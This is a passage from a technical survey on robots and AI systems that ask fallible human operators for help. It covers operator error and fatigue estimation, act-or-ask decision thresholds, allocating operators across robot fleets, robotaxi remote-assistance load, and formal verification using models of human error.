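A late outcome is still useful if the operator's condition changes slowly. The system can apply the evidence to the moment when the operator acted and then work forward to the present. But suppose an alert operator has a 10 percent chance of tiring with each task, a tired one has a 10 percent chance of recovering, and the system starts with a 50 percent probability that the operator is alert. If the system learns about a bad photo immediately, that probability falls to about 13 percent. If it learns about the photo ten tasks later, the probability that the operator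 is alert now falls only to 46 percent. Late reviews can therefore reveal lasting differences in skill but are little help in judging how tired someone is now.

The system learns even less about the operator when outcomes rarely become visible. Suppose an operator gives wrong answers 5 percent of the time when alert and 20 percent when tired, and the system again starts by treating the two states as equally likely. If it can check every answer, ten correct answers in a row raise the probability that the operator is alert from 50 percent to 85 percent. If only one wrong answer in a hundred causes a visible incident, 100 answers without an incident raise that probability to only 54 percent.

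The answers that the system can check may also be a biased sample. When the operator approves an action, the robot carries it out and the outcome may show that it was unsafe, but when the operator refuses, there is usually no way to tell whether the action would have been safe. An operator who refuses more and more safe actions as they tire could therefore appear to make no errors. The system shouldn't count missing outcomes as successes, and it can't ignore them either if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to go unchecked.

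Even a visible failure may not be the operator's fault. Suppose haze reduces the chance of a good photo to 30 percent for an alert operator and 10 percent for a tired one. If the system starts with an 80 percent probability that the operator is alert, a bad photo lowers it only to 76 percent. A system that doesn't account for the haze would lower it to 36 percent and might replace a good operator. Robots that escalate their hardest cases are especially prone to blaming the operator for difficult conditions. The robot's own mistakes cause similar confusion, as when it drops a bowl that the operator correctly told it to move.

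A system can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on outcomes. In Wray and colleagues' 2016 model of semi-autonomous cars, the car can beep at the driver and judge from the reaction whether they are paying attention. Costen and colleagues avoided such signals because a designer has to work out how each one relates to the operator's condition, which can be complicated and specific to the task. The designer may have to do that work anyway if the robot rarely learns whether an answer was right.

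## When should a robot ask, and whom?

A robot that can estimate how often its operator makes mistakes still has to decide whether to ask a particular question. A robot using KnowNo asks whenever its prediction set contains more than one option, regardless of who is on duty. A robot can instead compare the expected loss from acting alone with the expected loss from asking, which depends directly on the operator's error rate.

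### The act-or-ask threshold

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) compares two options for a robot arm that has just failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question and then act. The paper measures penalties in units of one retry. A correct repair counts as 1, a wrong repair adds 10 because the robot has to undo it and start again, and a question counts as 3 because it interrupts someone. The person names the true cause with probability 0.80, gives an uninformative reply with probability 0.15 and names a wrong cause with probability 0.05.

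Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. The average cost of acting alone is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (10 + 1) = 11 − 10p.

If the robot asks, it pays 3 and then follows any reply that names a cause. After an uninformative reply, it falls back on its own diagnosis. The average cost of asking is therefore

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The two costs are equal at p = 5/8.5, or about 0.59. The robot should ask when p is below this threshold and act when it is above. For a robot that is right 40 percent of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. For one that is right 80 percent of the time, the expected cost is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks.

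Now suppose the person is right only 60 percent of the time, wrong 25 percent, and still uninformative 15 percent. Asking costs 8 − 1.5p, and the threshold falls to 3/8.5, or about 35 percent. A robot that is right half the time should ask the more reliable person, but act alone if only the less reliable one is available.

The general formula is simple. If the person is right with probability q_c and wrong with probability q_w, a question costs C_a and a wrong repair adds C_w, then the threshold is

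p* = (q_c − C_a/C_w) / (q_c + q_w).

If asking carried no penalty, the robot should ask whenever its confidence is below the person's accuracy when they give a definite answer, which is 94 percent for the more reliable person and 71 percent for the other. A penalty for asking lowers that threshold. If the penalty is 3 for a question and 10 for a mistake, a person who is right 30 percent of the time or less is never worth asking.

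Wrong answers do more damage than vague ones, because a vague answer leaves the robot with its own diagnosis. If the less reliable person said "I can't tell" instead of guessing, so that they were vague 35 percent of the time and wrong only 5 percent, the threshold would rise from 35 to 46 percent. An operator's screen should therefore make it easy to answer "I can't tell."

When the penalty for a mistake is extremely large, the penalty for asking a question hardly matters. If a wrong action has a penalty of 1,000, the threshold with the more reliable person is 94 percent. A robot that is 95 percent sure would do better to act than to follow that person's answer, since it is slightly more accurate than they are. But acting still has an expected penalty of 51, so if a safe stop has a penalty of 20, the robot should stop. Pathak and Krishna leave this option out of their comparison.

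The formula also assumes that the person's vague replies are unrelated to the robot's mistakes. Take a robot that is right 55 percent of the time, with the original costs and replies. Asking costs 5.2 and acting costs 5.5, so the robot should ask. But suppose both have trouble with the same failures, and the robot is right in only 20 percent of the cases where the person gives a vague reply. Asking then costs 5.7, so the robot should act.

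### Do robots ask at the right time?

Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that the threshold is not new. Decision theorists have calculated the value of information this way since the 1960s. They mainly want to know whether current models make this decision well. To find out, Pathak and Krishna deliberately made a simulated robot arm fail, so that they knew the cause of every failure. In some runs, the arm dropped an object because they had weakened its grip or made the object heavier or more slippery. In others, it could not find an object because they had hidden it, removed it, given it an unfamiliar name or dimmed the lights.

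A small classifier trained on force measurements from the robot's wrist and gripper identified the cause of a dropped object 99 percent of the time, while no classifier trained on camera images did better than 55 percent. Images were enough to explain 91 percent of the failures to find an object.

They then showed camera images to six openly available vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. On dropped objects, the best model named the right cause 34 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for always guessing the most common cause. The models did little better on objects the robot could not find. When they had to give an answer, two models scored 39 and 42 percent on these failures, against 31 percent for the most-common-cause guess. This contradicts Pathak and Krishna's statement that no model beat that guess from images, but with only about 36 test cases, the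 difference could be chance.

The models' confidence ratings were not useful estimates of p. On a scale from 0 to 100, one model rated its confidence at 50 for every dropped object, and another always gave 100, even when it had just chosen "cannot be determined". Some models chose that option nearly every time it was listed last and almost never when it was listed first.

In the main test, each model could act on a diagnosis or ask the person a question. The researchers told the models the penalties and varied the penalty for asking from 1 to 10. At an accuracy of about 32 percent, a model should ask when that penalty is below about 5.3 and act when it is higher, but none of the models did this. The table shows how often each model asked, and how often it named the right cause after asking, where the researchers report this.

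| Model | How often it asked | Accuracy after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Always, at every price | 0.76 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Always, at every price | 0.81 |
| Pixtral | Always, at every price | not reported |
| InternVL3 | 77 to 97 percent | not reported |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 11 to 89 percent, depending on the wording of the prompt | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 | 19 to 29 percent | 0.76 |

The accuracies of 0.70 to 0.81 are far above what these models achieved alone, but close to the 0.80 that the researchers built into the replies. A program simulated the person who replied. It knew the true cause and picked a right, vague or wrong reply at random, whatever the model had asked. The experiment therefore shows that the models could use an answer, but it didn't test whether real people would give answers that good.

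The scripted replies were also unusually easy to use, because they named the cause in nearly the same words as the options on the model's list. When Pathak and Krishna reworded them as indirect remarks, such as a comment that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, Cosmos3-Nano's accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.48 and Qwen's from 0.79 to 0.54. The other two models were much less affected. A correct answer that the robot misreads has the same result as a wrong one. If the probability of a right answer in the formula is set to 0.48 and the share of vague replies stays at 15 percent, the threshold falls to roughly 21 percent.

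The models also asked narrow questions. Nearly all of Qwen's questions about missing objects asked the person to confirm one suspected cause, as did every question from Cosmos-Reason2. A real person might just answer "no", which would leave three of the four possible causes. The scripted person named a cause anyway, so the results don't reflect this weakness. The prompt in Austin was also a request for confirmation.

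Sometimes a robot does better to check its own sensors than to ask a person. Pathak and Krishna summarised the force measurements in ten lines of text, and four of the six models could then diagnose why objects were dropped, without images, more accurately than by always guessing the most common cause. Qwen also needed the images, and its accuracy rose from 31 to 51 percent. If reading the sensor carries a penalty of 0.5, Qwen's average total penalty is 0.5 + 11 − 5.1, or 6.4. Asking a person gives a total of 5.5 when the penalty for a question is 3, and 8.5 when it is 6. The robot should therefore ask when the penalty for a question is low and check its own sensors when it is high.

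For real robots, they recommend staging failures before deployment, measuring the model's accuracy on each type of failure, and using that accuracy in the formula. The operator should be tested the same way, since q_c and q_w matter as much as p.

### Learning when to ask

Instead of calculating a threshold, designers can train the robot to decide when to ask. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (Igbinedion, 2023) does this for a simulated robot that must reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. At every step, a small neural network chooses whether the robot or a helper picks the next move. Training rewards the network for reaching the goal and penalises it for using the helper.

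Without help, the robot reached the goal in 52 percent of runs. With no penalty for asking, it succeeded in 96 percent, but the helper influenced 71 percent of the route. A moderate penalty reduced the helper's share to 30 percent and success to 91 percent. The highest penalty reduced the helper's share to 13 percent and success to 62 percent. Most of the benefit of help thus came from a limited number of requests, which is encouraging if the operator may err on any request.

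During training, the helper was a program that always knew the shortest path, so the network could not learn where people make mistakes. Igbinedion also tested the system in a simulated university building with a real person who already knew the building well. Success rose from 7 to 93 percent, apparently over only 14 runs.

Learning to defer is a method from machine learning that takes the expert's errors into account during training. The classifier has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for passing the case to the expert. Each training example contains the correct answer and the answer that the expert actually gave. When the classifier answers, its loss is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. When it defers, its loss is a fixed charge c for the expert's time, plus 1 if the expert was wrong. The expected loss is lowest if the classifier defers on a case x exactly when

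P(expert is right on x) − c > P(classifier is right on x).

This is the act-or-ask threshold for an expert who never gives a vague reply, with c equal to C_a/C_w, except that the expert's accuracy can vary from case to case. Suppose a robot is right 70 percent of the time both in daylight and in the dark, while its operator is right 95 percent of the time in daylight and 60 percent in the dark. Half the cases occur in daylight and half in the dark, and c is 0.1. A robot that relied on the operator's average accuracy of 77.5 percent would never ask, because 0.775 − 0.1 is less than 0.70. A robot with a classifier that has learned how the operator's accuracy varies with light defers to the operator in daylight and acts alone in the dark, which raises overall accuracy from 70 to 82.5 percent.

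A classifier trained this way can also concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly, because it can leave the rest to the expert. But training it requires the expert's recorded answers to many examples, given under realistic conditions. If a new operator sees well in the dark, the classifier will still avoid asking them about dark scenes until someone retrains it.

### Asking the people nearby

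The idea that a robot should model its helpers as fallible goes back to robots in office buildings. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through a Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) observed that many of a robot's limitations do not affect the people around it. A robot that is lost in a corridor can ask someone in the nearest office where it is. But office workers have jobs other than supervising the robot.

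A year later, *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) formulated this as a POMDP. Earlier models had assumed that a helper was always available and right. This one gives each person a location, an availability (the probability that they reply at all), an accuracy (the probability that a reply is correct) and a penalty for asking. The robot uses all four to plan its route, so it may take a longer way round to pass someone reliable. The model also assumes that asking the same person again will produce the same answer, unlike taking a second reading from a noisy sensor.

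Their test problem shows that people's availability can affect the robot's plan in unexpected ways. The robot can head for either of two places, each with a person who could help. It reaches the intended place with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and it can't tell which one it has reached. Its next move earns 10 points if it suits the place and loses 10 if it doesn't. The robot loses 1 point if it asks the person there for its location and they reply, and nothing if they don't.

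Suppose both people are always right, but one replies 70 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The robot does better by heading for the person who replies less often, which earns 8.0 points on average, compared with 6.4 for heading for the other. The robot makes a mistake only if it ends up in the unintended place and gets no reply there, so it is better to have the more responsive person there. This reduces the probability of a mistake from 15 percent to 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5 percent.

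Rosenthal and colleagues had a robot learn, while it worked, how available and accurate the people in a new building were. The robot sometimes takes random actions to gather information. After each request, it updates its estimates for every place it might be, weighting each update by the probability it assigns to that place. It replans only when a statistical test shows that an estimate has changed significantly, which greatly reduces computation. After 5,000 simulated runs, the estimated availabilities were 67 and 41 percent, close to the true values of 70 and 40.

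That is far more requests than most office workers would tolerate. The method also has no independent record of the right answers, so a robot that is confidently wrong about its location will underrate people who correct it. Rosenthal and colleagues note that, for a similar reason, the robot will count some silences against the wrong person. Other systems learn about one shared operator by updating a belief after each outcome, but here the robot must also work out who was silent.

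The model assigns no penalty to an unanswered request, on the grounds that it did not bother anyone. This assumption suits a robot in a quiet corridor, but a car that waits at a junction for a reply holds up traffic whether or not the reply comes.

### Choosing among several operators

The most skilled operator available is not always the best one to ask, because they may already have too much to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes ARFA, a method that weighs skill against workload. ARFA rates each failure by the physical effort, mental effort and speed it requires. It also estimates a range for each operator's ability in each of these, and adjusts the ranges whenever that operator deals with a failure.

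For each new failure, the system calculates a score for every operator:

score = capability × (reward − share of past workload).

Capability is high if the operator's estimated abilities meet the requirements. The reward is higher for urgent failures and for operators who have been fast in the past. The score then subtracts the operator's share of all the time spent on failures so far. Suppose a local operator takes 30 seconds on average, a remote one takes 65, and both are fully capable. For a failure of the highest urgency, their rewards are 0.85 and 0.675. If the local operator accounts for 60 percent of the time spent so far and the remote operator for 40 percent, their scores are 0.25 and 0.275, so the remote operator gets the job despite being slower.

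The formula can favor the less capable operator when a failure is not urgent. With an urgency of 0.1 and an equal share of past work, the bracket is negative for both operators, about −0.35 for the local one and −0.38 for the remote one. Multiplying a negative number by a low capability moves it closer to zero, which raises the score. If the remote operator lacks the physical ability for the job and has a capability of 0.67, their score is −0.25, higher than the local operator's −0.35. A system that used this formula would need a separate rule to stop it from assigning people jobs they can't do.

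In simulations with one local and one remote operator, Genua and colleagues found that ARFA raised the share of failures resolved in time from 78 percent with random assignment to 95 percent. They then tested it with 20 people, who worked in pairs while a humanoid nursing robot collected medicines from shelves. The participants solved small Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed one of them, for example when it could not find a box or the box was too large to grip. The pairs resolved 69 percent of failures in time with random assignment and 85 percent with ARFA. The robot's total time waiting for help fell from 313 to 258 seconds, and the participants solved puzzles just as fast.

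"In time" here means within a limit that was shorter for urgent failures, so the results show that ARFA reduced late help but not that it reduced wrong answers. Even with ARFA, the remote operators met the limit in only 55 percent of their cases, while the local operators nearly always met it under both methods. The study did not test a simple rule such as always asking the local operator, which might have resolved even more failures in time while taking time from that person's other work.

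#### Deciding which robot gets help first

If there are more robots than operators, someone also has to decide which robots wait. Suppose two robots are stuck. The first loses 4 points for every minute it is stuck and takes 2 minutes to free, while the second loses 3 points a minute and takes half a minute. If the operator helps the first robot first, the two lose 15.5 points in total. Helping the second first reduces the loss to 11.5, even though that robot loses points more slowly. Operator errors can reverse the order. If nine in ten attempts to free the second robot fail, freeing it will take 5 minutes on average, and the operator should free the first robot first.

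The best order in which to help robots is hard to find when there are many robots and many steps. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, considered a single operator who speeds up some of the robots' tasks, with every task's duration known in advance. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. An exact solver took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each, and almost 5 minutes for three robots with 15 each.

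Chance failures make planning harder still. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) models delivery robots that pass through seven waypoints and may get stuck at each one until an operator helps. Each robot has 15 possible states, so ten robots together have about 577 billion. To avoid planning for all these combinations, the paper treats the problem as a restless bandit, in which a decision-maker can attend to only a few of many processes at a time while the others continue to change.

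Their solution attaches a penalty to using an operator. For each robot in its current state, they calculate the Whittle index, which is the penalty at which getting help and going without it would be equally good. Operators go to the robots with the highest indices. Each robot's index is calculated separately, so adding another robot does not change the existing ones. The method works only if raising the penalty never makes getting help the better choice where going without it was better before. This was true of 94 to 99.9 percent of the random examples they checked.

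On problems with up to four robots and two operators, which are small enough to solve exactly, the method was on average at most 13 percent worse than the best possible plan. On larger problems, it did better than the simpler rules it was compared with, and sending operators to stuck robots at random did worst. With nine robots and three operators, it chose an allocation in about two millionths of a second, compared with about a minute for a method that looked two steps ahead. But the gap between it and the best possible plan grew as the number of robots per operator rose, which is when good allocation matters most.

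Dahiya and colleagues assume that all operators are identical and that the designer knows how likely their help is to succeed. A real scheduler would have to combine Dahiya and colleagues' priorities with estimates of each operator's competence, like those in ARFA, and allow for operators whose competence depends on how busy they are.

### How load affects delay and error

Robotaxi companies run the largest systems of this kind. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports approximately 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. In a reply published by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), Waymo told the US Senate that a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo withheld the number of requests as a trade secret. None of the seven companies that replied disclosed how often its assistants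 intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Such a staff could handle about 2.2 queries per vehicle-hour, assuming that each query takes an agent 30 seconds and that agents are busy 80 percent of the time. Neither number comes from Waymo. At that rate, each agent answers 96 queries an hour, and 70 agents answer 6,720 for 3,000 vehicles. Given the 400,000 rides a week that Waymo reports, the staff could answer nearly three queries per ride.

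The result depends heavily on the assumed query time. At 10 seconds, the fleet could ask about 6.7 times per vehicle-hour, and at one minute only 1.1 times. Fewer than 70 agents may be available for a given request, because some belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, and each agent can answer only the types of request they have passed a test for. However, not every car is on the road at once, and Waymo states in its letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

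At 80 percent load, a pool of agents this large would rarely keep a car waiting. If requests arrive at random and query times vary in a typical way, the standard formula for call centres gives a 5 percent chance that all 70 agents are busy when a request arrives, and an average wait of about 2 seconds when they are. At 95 percent load, 57 percent of requests have to wait, for an average of almost 9 seconds. Above 100 percent, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. If demand suddenly doubled from the 80 percent level, the queue would grow by 84 requests a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would have to wait about six minutes.

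On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the late replies added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

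Under the assumptions above, 70 agents could answer one question for each of those 7,000 signals in about an hour. The backlog therefore suggests that the requests were tightly bunched, that they took much longer than 30 seconds, or that only some of the agents could answer them. A fleet can have enough agents for the average hourly load and still fail whenever many cars become uncertain for the same reason. The standard formula doesn't account for such bursts, because it assumes that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely.

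Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. Dahiya and colleagues assume that robots do not affect one another, so their indices could give a low priority to a car that is holding up ten others.

A long queue causes errors as well as delay. More answers arrive after the scene has changed, and agents are under pressure to reply quickly. Waymo says in its letter that it judges agents on both correctness and handling time, which may add to that pressure. Controlled studies have measured how workload affects accuracy.

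Errors then create more load. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, 20 percent of replies were vague or wrong. If each such reply led to one more question, with the same chance of another bad reply, the number of questions would rise by a quarter. Agents who were busy 80 percent of the time would then be busy all the time. If their error rate rose any further, questions would arrive faster than they could answer them.

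A fixed threshold for asking makes this worse, because robots keep asking at the same rate when answers become slower and less reliable. Suppose that in a busy period the penalty for asking a question rises from 3 to 5, and the operator is right 70 percent of the time and wrong 15 percent. The act-or-ask threshold falls from 59 to 24 percent. A robot that is right half the time should then stop asking and either act alone or stop safely, depending on how serious a mistake would be. To adjust its threshold, the robot needs to know how long the queue is.

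A company can also directly reduce the load on its remote staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests for confirmation. Whether this makes the cars safer depends on how often they misjudge a dark junction on their own and how often an overloaded agent would, and Waymo has published neither rate.

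## How can a system with a fallible operator be formally verified?

The safety of a robot that asks for help depends on how often it meets hazards, makes mistakes on its own and asks for help, and on how often the operator answers wrongly. In probabilistic model checking, an engineer includes these rates in a single mathematical model of the robot, its surroundings and the operator, and a program computes the probability that the whole system reaches an unsafe state. The calculation covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including those too rare to turn up in a test.

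*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that randomised algorithms worked. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers and railway equipment, and increasingly to robots. PRISM and Storm are two established programs for it.

### Computing the probability of an unsafe action

Suppose a robot meets 100 hazards on a mission. It escalates 2 percent of them, and the operator wrongly approves an unsafe action in 5 percent of those requests. Assume for now that the robot handles all the other hazards correctly. Each hazard then leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Let xₙ be the probability of at least one unsafe action when n hazards remain. Then x₀ = 0, and

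xₙ = 0.001 + 0.999 × xₙ₋₁.

The program applies this equation 100 times and gets 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

If the robot also mishandles just 0.1 percent of the hazards that it doesn't escalate, the probability of an unsafe action nearly doubles, to 18 percent. With no limit on the number of hazards, this probability is 100 percent for any error rate above zero, so the engineer has to specify a mission length or a failure rate per hour. Safety standards use safety integrity levels to set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

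The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the highest error rate the operator can have. To keep the chance of an unsafe action below 1 percent over 100 hazards, the operator can wrongly approve at most 0.5 percent of requests. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 600 staged hazards with no wrong approvals.

This example can be solved with a pocket calculator, but the number of states in a realistic model grows quickly, as it did for the delivery robots that share operators. The operator's error rate may also depend on the state of the rest of the system. In a model from *YAP* (2020), a tool for deriving safety controllers from hazard analyses, a worker who should stay out of a robot's work cell enters it anyway 20 percent of the time. The model treats mistakes and deliberate misuse alike.

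If a model is too large to solve, statistical model checking can simulate many random runs and count the failures. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) used this approach because its model included human physiology, which changes continuously. Estimating a probability of 9.5 percent to within 1 percentage point takes about 3,300 runs. But showing that a probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, so simulation is poorly suited to very rare accidents.

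### A drone planner that models its operator

Model checkers can also be used to design a robot's behaviour. If the robot has a choice of actions, the model checker can search for the strategy with the lowest probability of failure or the shortest expected mission. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues did this for a surveillance drone in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015), and extended the work with a detailed case study in *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016).

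The drone flies along a road network with six places to photograph. Its operator steers the camera and tells the drone to circle again if a picture is bad. At three checkpoints, the operator also chooses the next road. The software plans the rest of the route. Some routes cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

In the operator model, the workload for each picture is low or high with equal probability. In the main example, the operator takes a good picture with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. After ten pictures, the operator tires, which multiplies both probabilities by 0.7 and lowers the average chance of a good picture from 85 to about 60 percent.

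Feng and colleagues combined this with a model of the drone, which gave about 60,000 states, and used PRISM to find the best strategy for various goals. For a mission to three of the six places, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units. The operator's choice of roads affected this trade-off the most. Fatigue seemed to matter less than basic accuracy, probably because each extra circle takes 10 time units and each stretch of flight takes 60. By the numbers above, a tired operator adds only about 5 time units per place.

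The best plan also depended on the operator. The lowest-fuel plan used 8 units with an operator who always avoided restricted zones. It used only 5 with an operator who tended to choose risky roads, but it took the drone through a restricted zone. Saving fuel was the only goal in this test, so the second operator's preference for risky roads helped. A model checker optimises exactly what the engineer specifies, so the specification has to include any safety requirements.

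In the model, the operator often takes bad pictures but always recognises them, so poor camera work delays the drone but never lets it leave with an unusable picture. An engineer verifying a system like the one in Austin would have to add the possibility that the operator accepts a bad picture as good, which is the error that matters most for a robot that waits for approval. Feng and colleagues also had no data from real operators, and they describe their numbers as "fictional", though consistent with general trends in research on human performance.

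#### An operator who may choose anything

A model with fixed probabilities assumes the designer knows how often the operator will choose each road. In a second version, Feng and colleagues dropped this assumption and treated the mission as a stochastic game, a model with two players and chance events. They looked for the drone strategy that works best when the operator makes the least helpful choices possible. Although the operator isn't really an opponent, a strategy that works in this worst case also works for any other choices the model allows.

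This protection makes the plan much slower. If the operator chooses the road at every checkpoint, the expected mission time rises to about 3,500 units. Feng and colleagues therefore added a delegation probability, how often the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. The expected time falls as the operator delegates more often. A designer can also measure this probability in training more easily than the probability that the operator chooses each road at each checkpoint.

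Games can also represent a person who is unpredictable in some respects and follows known probabilities in others. Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) therefore propose stochastic games as a general model of human-robot interaction in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*. The main obstacle is computation. A new way of building the models let the researchers solve problems about 100 times larger than before, but they still report limits on size.

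### Searching for the worst human errors

Some researchers leave out error probabilities altogether. Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2017) do so in *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* because they say realistic values are not available, and they cite the fictional data in the drone study as an example. They also want to protect workers from every relevant hazard, however improbable.

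SAFER-HRC is a method for factories where people and robots work side by side. It describes the robot, worker, workspace and task in logical formulas. A program called Zot then searches for any sequence of events in which the risk becomes high and the protective measures, such as limits on the robot's speed or force, fail to reduce it in time. If Zot finds one within the search limits, it displays the events step by step, and the engineer can strengthen the protection and search again.

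The modelled worker can make errors of three kinds:

- Time-related errors: the worker repeats or omits an action, starts it too early or too late, stops too soon, or does something that belongs to another task.
- Space-related errors: the worker stands in the wrong place or leaves equipment there.
- Goal-related errors: the worker does the right action in the right place and at the right time, but does it badly, for example by not tightening a part.

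In the 2017 study, a worker and a robot assembled a pallet for a machine tool. Zot found a case in which the worker repeated an action and the robot could trap their arm. The risk stayed at the highest level for two consecutive steps, even though the robot's force was already limited. That limit had been enough when the modelled worker made no mistakes. The researchers added a speed limit.

Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics*, applied a fuller version to two industrial cases. In the first, a robot loaded workpieces onto a machine and a worker screwed them down. The search found hazards when the worker wandered into the robot's area or inspected a part at the wrong time. In the second, a mobile robot shared several workstations with two people. One of them could repeat an inspection while the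 robot's arm was moving back and put their head or arm in its way.

Another sequence from the second case resembles the Austin incident. A worker stops the robot to inspect a pallet but sends the signal to resume before inspecting it. The worker makes this mistake at step 3, and the arm endangers them at step 8. An investigator with only a record of the accident might blame the robot's movement, but the search also shows the early signal that led to it. Limits on force and speed, and a rule that kept the arm away from head height, reduced the risk.

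Each search took between five and eight minutes, partly because the researchers restricted it. The 2019 searches covered only 40 or 60 time steps and allowed at most four errors in a task of about 20 actions. This cap rests on an unstated assumption that workers rarely make more than four errors. If each action independently goes wrong 5 percent of the time, the searches exclude only 0.3 percent of tasks, but that share rises to 4.3 percent if the error rate is 10 percent.

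The model also allows very unlikely behaviour, such as a worker throwing themselves at the robot. Because the model has no probabilities, an engineer has to use judgement to decide which sequences of actions to protect against. Askarpour and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add error probabilities in later work to estimate how much each error matters.

A worst-case model is less useful for estimating how often something will go wrong. In the example with 100 hazards, an operator who may approve anything raises the chance of an unsafe action to 87 percent, which is the chance that the robot asks at least once. Limiting the operator to a single wrong approval doesn't lower this figure, because they could make it at the first request. The robot therefore needs some other protection when it asks for approval.

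### Operator models fitted to data

An engineer can also fit the operator model to observed behaviour instead of choosing probabilities or assuming the worst. Researchers did this in 2017 for a mission in which a person flies a small drone to find a target, and a ground robot then drives to it by itself. They treated the pilot and drone as one unit and used experiments with the pilot to fit a linear Gaussian model, in which the result is a linear function of what the pilot is trying to do, plus a random error that follows a bell curve. They then used a verification program to predict how well the mission would go if the pilot watched the drone directly or flew by its video feed, and compared the predictions with real trials.

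As an invented example, suppose the error in the target's reported position follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 metre when the pilot sees the target directly and 2 metres when the pilot uses video. If the ground robot can find anything within 3 metres of the reported position, it succeeds 99.7 percent of the time with direct sight and 87 percent with video. The calculation uses only the measured spread of a pilot's errors, so it doesn't require an explanation of why one pilot is better than another. But large errors are very unlikely under a bell curve. With video, the chance of an error above 10 metres comes out at less than one in a million, even though a pilot who mistakes another object for the target could easily be that far off.

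A model can also be fitted to a simulated person. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) simulated a driver who follows another car and adjusts speed to keep a safe distance. They built the simulation in ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, remember and decide. ACT-R is too complicated for a model checker, so they used a learning algorithm that feeds the simulation many sequences of distances, records its reactions and builds a much simpler state machine that reacts the same way. With four levels of distance, the state machine had 13 states and 52 transitions.

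They then treated the driver, the traffic and sensor errors as opponents in a game and used the model checker UPPAAL to work out when the automation should step in. The automation does nothing when the driver is safe, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. UPPAAL found a strategy that always keeps the car behind the one in front until it reaches its destination.

The formal requirement behind this guarantee only forbids the car from reaching the other car's position, so following dangerously closely would satisfy it. The simplified driver always reacts the same way to the same sequence of distances, unlike real drivers. In the published sample of a run, the car twice speeds up while the automation is supposed to leave the driver in charge, although the driver model had chosen to brake or hold its speed. This mismatch may arise because the values in the sample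 come from different moments. No real drivers took part, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues say that tests with people are still necessary.

A learned model can leave some of a person's behaviour unspecified instead of guessing. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) started with a table that other researchers had derived from human behaviour, showing how strongly a person prefers each action in each situation. They turned the table into a model for a new scenario, but left the person's behaviour open where the table did not determine it. The robot then plans for the worst behaviour only in those gaps.

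### When the operator model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof about a system with an operator is only as reliable as its model of the operator. In the first example, if real operators wrongly approve 20 percent of requests instead of the assumed 5 percent, the true figure is 33 percent, not 9.5 percent.

Mistakes in the model can be hard to notice. In the code for the drone game in PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, one line covers an operator who is both tired and under high workload. It should lead to a good picture with some probability and a bad one otherwise, but both outcomes lead to a good picture, so this operator never gets a bad one. This looks like a typing error, since the version without a game has the correct line, and it is unclear whether the published results came from this code. PRISM would still compute a mathematically correct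 answer for the model with the error.

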